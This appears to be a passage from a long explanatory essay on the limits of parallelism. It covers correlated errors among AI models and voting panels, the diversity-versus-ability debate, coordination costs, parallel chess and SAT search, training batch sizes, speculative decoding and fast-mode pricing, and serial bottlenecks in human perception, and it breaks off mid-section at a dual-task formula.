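
With more than two possible answers, the most popular one can be right even if most voters are wrong. A correct answer that 30 per cent of voters give will win if the other 70 per cent scatter over dozens of alternatives, but it will lose if 40 per cent agree on the same mistake. In that case, adding voters makes the loss more certain.

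### Shared mistakes

Condorcet's voters err independently, but people who went to the same school or models trained on the same web pages do not. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. If each agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ errors has variance

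$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}.$$

Independent agents would need to number only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

to get the same variance. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. The limit is $1/\rho$, so a crowd of any size is worth at most five.

Correlation does much less harm when there is a good verifier. If normally distributed scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the best of $N$ attempts beats the mean by about 11 per cent less than it would if the attempts were independent. That percentage is the same for every $N$, and the lead still grows as $N$ increases. Ten thousand agents with similar habits may therefore be poor at choosing an answer by vote but still good at finding one that a verifier can confirm.

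Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $\rho$ for nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two similar sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel.

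Some of these errors are debatable, because many of the items were ambiguous and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. This scoring also makes the human panels in Kohli's comparison look better; they were equivalent to four to six independent judges. But on a separate test with fixed right answers, the nine models were again equivalent to only two independent judges.

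The pattern holds well beyond nine models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design. If this continues, it will become harder to assemble a varied team from the best models.

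Buying from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with a simple classifier. The correlation of errors was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. Yet the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both accept the same one at the rate

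$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Modestly improving each model's accuracy can reduce shared errors more than taking one of the models from a different supplier. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false claims get past both. Reducing $\rho$ to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2 per cent. Keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent.

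Pairwise correlation does not determine how often all the models in a group fail together, either. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three fail together on a quarter of the questions if the third errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, but they never all fail if the third errs exactly when only one of the first two is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in the study missed the same 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, about twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among their answers or rule for choosing which model to ask could therefore have scored above 94.8 per cent. The 5.2 per cent comes from only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

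In other cases, at least one model has the right answer but is outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A reliable verifier would improve on the majority vote by up to 14 percentage points, far more than adding a sixteenth model would.

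Copies of one model share even more. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer five times out of five on 97.4 per cent of the questions in an American law school admission test. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting among five samples corrected only 18 answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models that can answer with or without reasoning first. On a set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38 per cent of the time without reasoning and 51 per cent with it. Reasoning raised the rate of matching errors in all ten comparisons. Voting remained at least as useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the model usually got wrong.

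One way to make copies of a model differ is to give them different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this on 50 olympiad-level maths problems, taking a vote over eight attempts at each. When every copy had the same instructions, the vote averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Mixing four problem-solving strategies among the voters gave 38 to 40. A smaller model with the same eight attempts averaged 31. According to the competition's hosts, the larger model solves about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, so without a verifier to pick out correct answers, the vote missed many problems the model could solve.

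### Can diversity beat ability?

If similar agents get stuck in the same places, the best individuals may not make the best team. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made this argument with a simulation and a theorem, and both have been influential far outside mathematics.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. The agent (1, 4, 11) looks one, four and eleven places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three jumps helps. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can improve the result. Ten agents picked at random reached 94.5 on average, and the ten agents with the best individual scores reached 92.6. The best ten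 tended to have the same numbers in their lists, so when one was stuck the others often were too. When Hong and Page let the numbers run up to 20, the random group's lead grew from 2.0 points to 2.6. With groups of twenty and the original range, it shrank to 0.9.

The theorem's main assumptions are that every agent sometimes fails to find the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one agent, and that one agent is better than all the others. If agents are drawn at random from the population, with repeats allowed, a big enough group will include every type, so it will always reach the best solution. The top scorers from a much bigger draw will all be copies of the single best agent, so they will sometimes all get stuck on the same worse solution, and the random group will do better.

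*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) disputes nearly every part of this argument. The theorem is false as stated because an agent might move between two equally good solutions without improving, so it needs the extra assumption that no two solutions tie. The corrected theorem adds little to its assumptions. In Thompson's example, each roll of a die picks one of six agents. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce at least fifty copies of the best agent, and a group of those copies does no better than one copy alone. Employers don't choose staff this way, and people can divide up work, as house painters do when they paint different walls. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than a typical random group, so Thompson attributed the original result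 to randomness rather than diversity.

The replies to Thompson concede the gap in the theorem but not the other criticisms. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though it values the point about randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) notes that the tie is easy to rule out and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6 per cent.

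Grim and colleagues then found a more serious problem, which is that the best-performing agents are lucky rather than expert. The values on the circle are random, so an agent that does best on one landscape has no advantage on the next. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in value, so that skill on one landscape carried over to others, groups of experts usually beat diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when.

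Thompson seems right about the theorem, and Hong and Page seem right that choosing a team by its members' scores on a single test can fill it with near-duplicates, which is a narrower claim than their slogan. The assumption about copies is absurd for job applicants but closer to the truth for AI, since a laboratory can run fifty copies of its best model. The assumption that somebody can always improve on a bad answer is less realistic, since Chen's 67 models all got stuck on the same problems.

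### A bound on what a team can learn

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, approached diversity through information theory. Let $X$ be the question, $Y$ the right answer, and $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ everything the agents write. What their output reveals about the answer cannot exceed the uncertainty that the question leaves open:

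$$I(Z_1,\dots,Z_n;Y \mid X) \le H(Y \mid X).$$

For a question with four equally likely options, the right-hand side is two bits, so once a team has extracted both bits, adding agents provides no further information about the answer.

The bound is true of any team, diverse or not, so it cannot explain why identical agents stop helping early. For that, Yang and colleagues add a model in which a team has $K$ "effective channels", meaning sources of evidence that do not repeat each other. Each channel uncovers any missing piece of evidence with probability $\alpha$, independently of the rest. The share of the uncertainty that remains is then at most

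$$(1-\alpha)^K.$$

This is the best-of-N formula with pieces of evidence in place of solutions. In the model, diverse agents do better because they raise $K$ or $\alpha$, and identical agents level off because $K$ stops growing. The model assumes, rather than derives, that $K$ stops growing, so the evidence for this has to come from the experiments.

Yang and colleagues ran teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. Sixteen identical agents voting averaged 65.3 per cent, while two agents with different models and different assigned personas averaged 67.7 per cent. The best result for fully diverse teams of any size was 76.9 per cent.

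The comparison favours diverse teams because the figure for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model. A buyer would use the strongest model, and the paper's main comparison does not show whether two diverse agents would beat sixteen copies of it. Kohli makes the same point about panels of AI judges, which easily beat their average member but often do not beat their best one.

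The researchers also estimated $K$ from how different the agents' texts were. On a set of science questions, the estimate rose from 1.20 for identical voters to 1.52 for fully diverse ones, and accuracy rose from 81.3 to 87.5 per cent. Between these extremes, different personas raised the estimate to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points, while different models raised the estimate to only 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents with different personas seem to write differently without thinking very differently, which fits how little Nitarach gained from mixed instructions.

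### The cost of keeping everyone informed

So far, extra agents have done harm only in votes, but they can also do real damage when they have to coordinate. A group of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so if every agent must keep up with every other, the work of coordinating grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Fred Brooks partly based his warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later on this count.

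Suppose that each agent adds 10 units of output and each pair costs 0.5. Total output is

$$Q(n) = 10n - 0.5\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Agent number $n+1$ adds 10 units and forms $n$ new pairs, for a net gain of $10 - 0.5n$. The twenty-first agent adds nothing, so output peaks at 105 units with 20 or 21 agents. With 41 agents, output is zero because coordinating with each other takes all their effort. Six agents already produce half the peak output, so doubling what they produce takes more than three times as many agents. If the work can be divided between two teams, two separate teams of 20 would produce 210 units, compared with 10 for one team of 40.

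A hierarchy needs fewer links. If 40 of the 41 agents report to the other one, the group needs 40 links instead of 820, and output rises from zero to 390 units. But if each link uses the same amount of capacity from both agents it connects, the lead agent uses 0.25 units on each of its 40 links, which is its entire capacity. A larger group therefore needs more layers. With ten reports to each manager and three layers below the top, 1,111 agents need only 1,110 links, compared with 616,605 if every agent were linked to every other.

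The layers that make a large team practical also delay and distort messages. A message between two agents at the bottom may have to pass through five others, each of which takes time and may drop something important. This hardly matters when the agents are working through a pile of documents, but when one agent's next step depends on what another has just found, every relay slows the work.

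## How machine search, learning and text generation parallelise

Engineers can run the same program on one processor and then on a thousand, and compare the results. Nobody can make such a well-controlled comparison with people, so the most precise measurements of what extra hardware adds to thinking come from machines.

### Chess and Go

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. It gets much of its strength from pruning, which means skipping parts of the tree that cannot affect its choice. Suppose the program has found that its first candidate move keeps the game level. If the first reply it tries against the second candidate wins its queen, it can reject that candidate without looking at the other replies. This method, alpha-beta search, saves the most when the program tries the best moves first. Leiserson (2018), in *Speculative Parallelism & Leiserchess*, a lecture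 at MIT, gives the number of positions that it then examines at the far end of the tree as

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1,$$

where $b$ is the number of legal moves in each position and $d$ is how many moves ahead the program looks, counting both players' moves. Without pruning the number is $b^d$. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, so looking six moves ahead takes 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion.

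Pruning also makes the search hard to divide among processors, because what the program can skip depends on what it has already found. Suppose 35 processors start together, each searching a different first move. They all start without a score to beat, so each has to examine 44,099 positions. Together they do 18 times as much work as a single processor would and finish in slightly more than half the time.

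A better rule is called "Young Siblings Wait". The program searches one candidate move first and starts on the others in parallel only when it has a score to compare them with. In the example, searching each of the other 34 moves then means examining only 1,225 positions. The first move still takes 44,099, but the program can apply the same rule again inside that part of the tree. Real programs often fail to search the best move first, though, and then the other processors examine positions that a single processor would have skipped. Leiserson concludes that parallel search of this kind always wastes some work in practice.

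Stockfish, the leading chess program, uses a looser scheme. All its threads (streams of instructions, usually one per processor core) search the same position and share a table of results, without a coordinator assigning the work. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second.

Its developers measure the gain in Elo, a rating of playing strength. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, with a draw counted as half a win. *Useful data*, the project's page of test results, reports that eight threads beat one thread by 179 points in games with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. One thread with eight times as long beat one thread with the normal time by 218 points. The page describes this as roughly 82 per cent efficiency, which is the ratio of the rating gains, not of the speeds. If each of the three doublings of time adds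 the same number of points, 179 points correspond to about two and a half doublings, so eight threads were worth about as much as giving one thread 5.5 times as long. The result was similar in games with ten seconds per player.

The page labels those tests "older". A newer set counts the positions searched instead of the time. In very fast games, 64 threads had to search about twice as many positions as one thread to play equally well, so they give about a 32-fold speedup if every thread runs as fast as it would alone. The proportion of extra positions shrank as games got longer. The developers extrapolate to an efficiency of 80 per cent or more for over 300 threads in long tournament games, which they call a leap of faith.

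Other tests with small numbers of threads or cores found much the same. In *Stockfish 8*, a post on a chess programming forum, Andreas reported 3,000 games with an earlier version of Stockfish. One thread with double the time scored 51 per cent against two threads, so adding the second thread was equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.9 times. In a 2024 discussion, *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, the programmer Andrew Grant reported that doubling the cores was almost as good as doubling the time in tests of another engine, Torch. The gap widened at 16 cores and above, though Grant attributed part of that to ratings bunching together at the top.

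That bunching affects extra time as well as extra threads. *time odds matches*, a series of experiments from 2021, played engines against copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. Going from one second per move to two gained the old engine Fruit 2.1 about 121 Elo points and Stockfish 14 only 38. Going from eight seconds to sixteen gained them 112 and 24. Stockfish drew more than four-fifths of these games, which limits how many points a better player can gain. The extra thinking time that would produce the same gain is therefore a better measure of how well a search runs in parallel than Elo gains compared across engines.

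Improving a program can help more than giving it more computation. The Stockfish developers estimate that Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play as well in one-minute games. Even with eight times as long, Stockfish 14 lost by 46 points on one set of openings.

Go programs search differently. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board, played out one line at a time from the current position and used the results to decide which line to explore next. It favoured moves that had done well so far, with a bonus for moves it had seldom tried. A separate processor can evaluate positions, but the results of earlier lines improve the choice of the next one, so a thread that doesn't wait for them makes a worse choice.

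*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared two versions of AlphaGo. The single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and the distributed version used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. Both had 40 threads exploring the tree, so the extra hardware presumably evaluated positions. The distributed version won 77 per cent of their games, a lead of about 210 Elo points for 22 times as many GPUs, or some 47 points per doubling. The match did not include a single machine given 22 times as long per move, so it doesn't show how much of the extra hardware was wasted. A better evaluator saved far more computation, since one pass through AlphaGo's network for judging positions was almost as accurate as playing out many games with its strongest move-picking network and took 15,000 times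 less.

### Splitting a logical puzzle

A satisfiability problem is to decide whether the variables in a list can each be set to true or false so that every one of a set of conditions is met. Mathematicians and chip designers translate many other problems into this form. Programs called SAT solvers try out values, and when they reach a contradiction, they record a new condition that rules out the same mistake elsewhere.

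*Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022) describes two ways to use many processors on one such problem. In a portfolio, different solvers all work on the whole problem until one of them solves it. In divide and conquer, each solver gets a simpler part of the problem. Cube-and-conquer is a form of divide and conquer in which one program produces "cubes", sets of decisions such as "$x$ is true and $y$ is false", that together cover every possibility. Other solvers then work through the cubes independently.

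The best-known case is the question of whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They split the problem into a million cubes, and 800 cores finished in about two days what would have taken one core over four years. Each cube took a little over two minutes on average, so adding many more cores would have shortened the run, until it took only as long as the hardest single cube.

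Chess programs can't split their work like this, because one core's result can make another core's work unnecessary. To prove that no colouring exists, a solver has to rule out every cube, so all of the cores' work is needed. If a valid colouring did exist, the search could stop as soon as any core found it, and some of the work on other cubes would have been wasted.

When the cores work separately, what one solver learns from a contradiction can't help the others. As a compromise, Heule and colleagues split each of the million cubes again, into billions in all, and had a single solver take the pieces of each original cube in sequence, so that it could reuse what it had learned. MallobSat, a solver for large clusters, instead passes learned conditions between processors. *GaloisSAT* (2026) describes this sharing as efficient but notes that MallobSat needs hundreds to thousands of cores, at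 significant cost.

Near-proportional speed-ups also depend on a good split. According to *North-East Lattice Paths Avoiding k Collinear Points via Satisfiability* (2025), the splitting program spends a significant amount of time looking for decisions that divide the problem into halves of roughly equal difficulty. *AlphaMapleSAT* (2024) explains that the program tries out candidate splits, which is slow but often saves much more time later. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) adds that refuting each cube should take distinct reasoning, since otherwise the solvers repeat each other's work. General-purpose splitting tools were good enough for that paper's problem, but in some earlier cases mathematicians had to design the split by hand, and that work didn't parallelise.

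A solver is also often only one part of a larger program. In *Distributed Incremental SAT Solving with Mallob*, Schreiber (2025) ran 587 planning problems at once on 2,348 cores, with four cores for each problem. The significant speed-ups came in several kinds of planning problem where the solver took up much of the running time, as Amdahl's law would predict.

### Training in batches

A neural network learns through repeated small changes to its weights. At each step, the training program processes a batch of examples, calculates from each one a direction in which to change the weights, and updates them using the average. In data parallelism, every chip (or group of chips) holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. The examples within a batch can therefore be processed in parallel, but the steps must run in order because each one starts from the weights the previous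 step produced.

A single example is a noisy guide to the right direction, and averaging removes the noise. With small batches, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so twice the chips train the network in half the time. Once the average is accurate, further examples only confirm it, and the network has to move before it can find out which way to go next. McCandlish and colleagues named the size at which this starts to matter the critical batch size in 2018, and summed up the trade-off in a formula. If a network needs $S$ steps and $E$ examples to reach a given quality, then

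$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1.$$

$S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps needed with very large batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples needed with very small ones. The critical batch size, as *Power Lines* (2025) also defines it, is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. With batches ten times as big, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples. The larger batches therefore use 5.5 times as much computation to remove only 45 per cent of the steps.

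For language models, the critical size grows with the length of training. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula in 2024, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used to choose its own batches:

$$B_{\text{crit}} = 22.91\, n^{0.47},$$

where $n$ is the number of training tokens and the batch size is also in tokens. The size of the model made little difference. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise reports that the critical size grows with compute mostly because bigger models train on more text.

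By this formula, a run on a trillion tokens can use batches of about 10 million tokens and takes about 100,000 steps. A run on ten trillion tokens can use batches of about 30 million and takes about 340,000 steps. Ten times the data therefore lets a run use about three times as many chips, but the run also needs about 3.4 times as many steps, which must happen one after another. These figures are rough, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth in batch size using a model with only 302 million parameters.

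The limit is also less strict than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million. The loss, a measure of prediction errors, stayed within 0.004 even with batches of 2 million, so all the batches tested seemed to be below the critical size. How large a batch a laboratory can use depends on its training method and on how much loss it will accept.

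The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 per cent fewer steps. With enough chips to process the bigger batches without lengthening each step, training would be 1.75 times as fast.

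Adding chips cannot make a training step instantaneous. The data has to pass through the network's layers in order, the corrections have to pass back through them in reverse, and the chips have to exchange results before the next step. A run of 340,000 steps over 90 days allows about 23 seconds per step. If communication delays meant that each step took at least one second, the run would take at least about four days. The essayist Gwern, in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, guesses that such delays would make additional GPUs useless once one data centre had around a million of them.

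Gwern also considers how training might become much more serial, for instance if a new method worked best with millions of steps on tiny batches. A run might then be able to use only a few dozen GPUs, however many the data centre had. If one company had a chip that completed each step 50 times as fast as anyone else's, a run that took that company half a year would take its competitors 25 years. Gwern puts the probability of such a shift below 25 per cent. The opposite shift, toward models that learn from the results of large searches, would suit existing data centres well, because much of the search could run in parallel.

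### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its tokens one after another, so a chip serving a single user spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Once it has loaded the weights, the chip can process several tokens in little more time than one. It can use that spare capacity to generate text for other users at the same time, or to speed up a single user's text through speculative decoding.

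In speculative decoding, a small, fast model (or some simpler method) predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in one pass, keeps those before the first mistake, and adds one token. The resulting text is statistically the same as what the main model would have written alone. The method works because checking a chain of steps is easy to parallelise even when producing it is not, as with the circuit value problem.

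If each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being right when all the earlier ones were right, a draft of five tokens yields an average of 3.7 tokens per pass. A draft of ten yields 4.6, and no draft, however long, averages more than five. Longer drafts also take longer to check, so the speed-up rises and then falls as drafts get longer, as *LibraSpec* (2026) proves under simple assumptions. Drafting the next tokens while the main model checks the previous ones helps somewhat, but *Double* (2026) shows that the speed-up from this overlap cannot exceed the ratio between the two models' speeds.

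A system can do better by drafting several alternative continuations, so that one wrong guess doesn't end the run. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, worked out how much this can achieve. If $P$ is the number of tokens that the main model can check at once, the expected number of tokens gained per pass is at most

$$\frac{\mu+\mu_{(2)}}{\mu^2}\,\log P + O(1),$$

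where $\mu$ measures how unpredictable the next token is, $\mu_{(2)}$ is a related measure of how much that varies, and $O(1)$ stands for a constant. A simple case shows where the logarithm comes from. If every token were a coin toss between two words, drafting all the possible continuations for ten tokens would take 2,046 guesses, and covering an eleventh token would take twice as many. Doubling the parallel capacity therefore adds a fixed number of tokens instead of doubling the speed. The proof treats drafting as free and assumes that every token is equally hard to predict on average, which isn't true of real text. Pankratov and Alistarh found that the bound tracked the performance of a well-optimised system on Llama models.

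Measured speed-ups are modest. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested the method on code-editing tasks, using drafts that reused word sequences from earlier in the text. The best fixed draft length, five tokens, made the model about 2.1 times as fast. Always knowing in advance how many guesses would be right would have raised this to about 2.75 times. Both figures are for a single request at a time. When the chip served more requests together, the gain from fixed drafts fell quickly, because checking wrong guesses took capacity that the other requests needed. An operator can therefore use the same hardware to speed up one line of thought or to run more of them, but not fully for both.

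### The price of speed

Anthropic sells that choice directly. According to its *Fast mode*, customers can run the same model up to 2.5 times as fast at a higher price per token. The company says only that it uses a configuration that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency". Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists standard prices of \$8 per million tokens read and \$40 per million written for its strongest generally available model. Fast mode doubles both prices. It also doubles the prices for Claude Opus 5, which writes 52.8 tokens per second at standard speed according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 would take about 32 minutes to write a line of reasoning 100,000 tokens long, or just under 13 at fast mode's top speed.

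A fast agent uses 2.5 times as many tokens per hour as a normal one, and each token costs twice as much, so the fast agent costs five times as much per hour. For the same hourly cost, a customer can run one agent at 2.5 times normal speed or five agents at normal speed. Speed was much more expensive in February 2026, when Willison (2026), in *Claude*, recorded that the first fast mode cost six times the standard price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported the same 2.5-fold increase in speed, so a fast agent then cost as much per hour as fifteen normal-speed agents.

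By Amdahl's law, five ordinary agents finish as soon as the fast one if a quarter of the job has to run in order, and sooner if the serial share is smaller. If the share is above 40 per cent, no number of ordinary agents can match the fast one. Idle agents use no tokens, so the whole job should in principle cost half as much with a team, but coordination can cancel that saving. Anthropic's teams of research agents used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. At that rate, a team would cost almost twice as much as one fast agent, though its work may be more thorough.

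Faster writing does not shorten the time an agent spends waiting for other software. An agent that waits for tests and searches 40 per cent of the time would complete its work only 1.56 times as fast. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other interactive work, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

These prices are only a rough guide to the trade-off. They come from one company, they reflect what customers will pay as well as what the hardware costs, and "up to" means the gains may be smaller.

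### The speed-ups compared

The speed-ups in this table don't share a common scale. The chess figures are playing strength converted into an equivalent amount of time, the training figures are numbers of steps, and the text figures are in tokens per second.

| Computation | What splits | What must wait | Measured speed-up | How far the figure transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess search | Examining different positions | Pruning, which needs earlier results | About 5.5 times with 8 threads; about 32 times with 64 | To searches with a quick way of scoring positions and a shared memory; hardly to agents that communicate in messages |
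| Go search (AlphaGo, 2016) | Evaluating positions | Choosing which line to explore next | Not measured in time; 22 times the GPUs won 77% of games | Poorly, since it is one match between two versions of one program |
| Cube-and-conquer | Solving separate cubes | Choosing the split; the hardest cube | Near-proportional with a good split; 800 cores did over four years of one core's work in two days | To exhaustive checks that divide into even, independent parts |
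| Training a language model | Examples within a batch | Each update of the weights | Nearly proportional up to the critical batch size; growing batches cut steps by 43% in one case | To other training runs with similar methods; not to how fast a trained model thinks |
| Writing text | Arithmetic within a token; checking drafts | Each new token | About 2.1 times from speculative decoding; up to 2.5 times in fast mode | To most tasks that a model does by writing, with larger gains on predictable text and none on waiting for tools |

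## Serial and parallel processing in a single brain

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, roughly a million times as long as a computer chip takes for one step. But the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, and huge numbers of them work at once. Anything people do quickly must therefore take only a few steps, with many neurons active at each one.

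### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the speed of neurons to infer limits on what the brain could be computing. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a later paper from Feldman's group, restates the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. At around five milliseconds per step, that leaves time for about a hundred steps, one after another. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks, so the brain had to be working very differently.

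The argument limits how many steps recognition can take in sequence, but it hardly limits the total computation. If a billion neurons take part in each step, a hundred steps are 100 billion operations, each of which may combine thousands of inputs. A hundred steps is about the depth of one pass through a 96-layer transformer. As with a trained network, much of the serial computation happened earlier, during the years a child spends learning what dogs look like.

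Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) tightened the limit in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*. They flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked people to respond only to those that contained an animal. People were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median response time of 445 milliseconds. Much of that time goes on making the movement, so they also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The signals for photographs with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. At five milliseconds per step, that is only 30 steps, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth between brain areas. This limit applies to a rough yes-or-no judgement, and describing the scene takes longer.

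In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained participants on a set of photographs for three weeks. Participants still categorised new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that the number of processing stages "cannot be compressed", even with practice.

### Searching a display

Finding one letter among thirty seems well suited to parallel processing, because each letter can be checked without identifying the others. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) tested whether the brain does it in parallel. Six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one key if they saw the target and another if they did not. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a blue letter or an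 S, so a single feature distinguished it. In the other it was a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the Ts.

Each extra letter on the card added only 3 milliseconds to the time people took to find a blue letter or an S. When the target was a green T, each extra letter added 29 milliseconds if the target was there and 67 if it wasn't. This is roughly the pattern expected if people check one letter at a time and stop when they find the target, since they then check about half the letters on average when it is there. Treisman and Gelade concluded that the brain registers colours and shapes across the whole display in parallel, but has to direct attention to one item at a time to combine them. Even after two people had completed 1,664 trials with the green T, their search times still rose in a straight line with the number of letters.

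If that is right, the brain works in series on a task that could be done in parallel. One person needs about 2.4 seconds to confirm that a card with 30 letters has no green T. Thirty people with one letter each would need about half a second, ignoring the time to collect their answers and the wait for the slowest. The speed-up is only about fivefold because each person still has to look and press a key.

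A parallel process can also produce a rising line, so the line does not prove that people check items one by one. Suppose that checking a letter takes 60 milliseconds with full attention, and that attention can spread evenly over all the letters at once. With 30 letters, each gets a thirtieth of the attention, and all the checks finish after 1.8 seconds, the same time that 30 checks in a row would take. If the checks finish at random moments and the freed attention spreads over the remaining letters, this process also reproduces the steeper slope when the target is absent. The psychologist James Townsend worked out in the 1970s how parallel processes can mimic serial ones in this way.

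Treisman and Gelade themselves had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. This sometimes took three seconds, longer than finding the green T, but the search didn't look serial because times levelled off as the display grew. Pashler (1987) found that people were substantially faster when the display held extra copies of the target, and proposed that people search one clump of items at a time, checking all the items in a clump in parallel. Search times that rise with display size are therefore weaker evidence of serial search than flat times are of parallel search.

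### Two tasks at once

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews experiments on the limits of doing two things at once. A person might hear a tone and see a letter a moment later, and have to press a key according to the tone's pitch and name the letter. The shorter the gap between tone and letter, the longer the person takes to respond to the letter, often by a millisecond for each millisecond cut from the gap. The delay appears even when one response is spoken and the other uses a hand or foot, so competition for the same muscles cannot be the whole cause.

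Pashler's explanation is a bottleneck in choosing what to do, like a bank with one teller. The second customer can fill in a form while the first is at the window, and the first can count the money after leaving it, but the teller serves only one at a time. Let $A$ be the time to perceive a stimulus, $B$ the time to choose a response, $C$ the time to carry it out, and $g$ the gap between the two stimuli. If the first task reaches the bottleneck first, the response time for the second is

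$$R_2=\max(A_1+B_1-g,\;A_2)+B_2+C_2.$$

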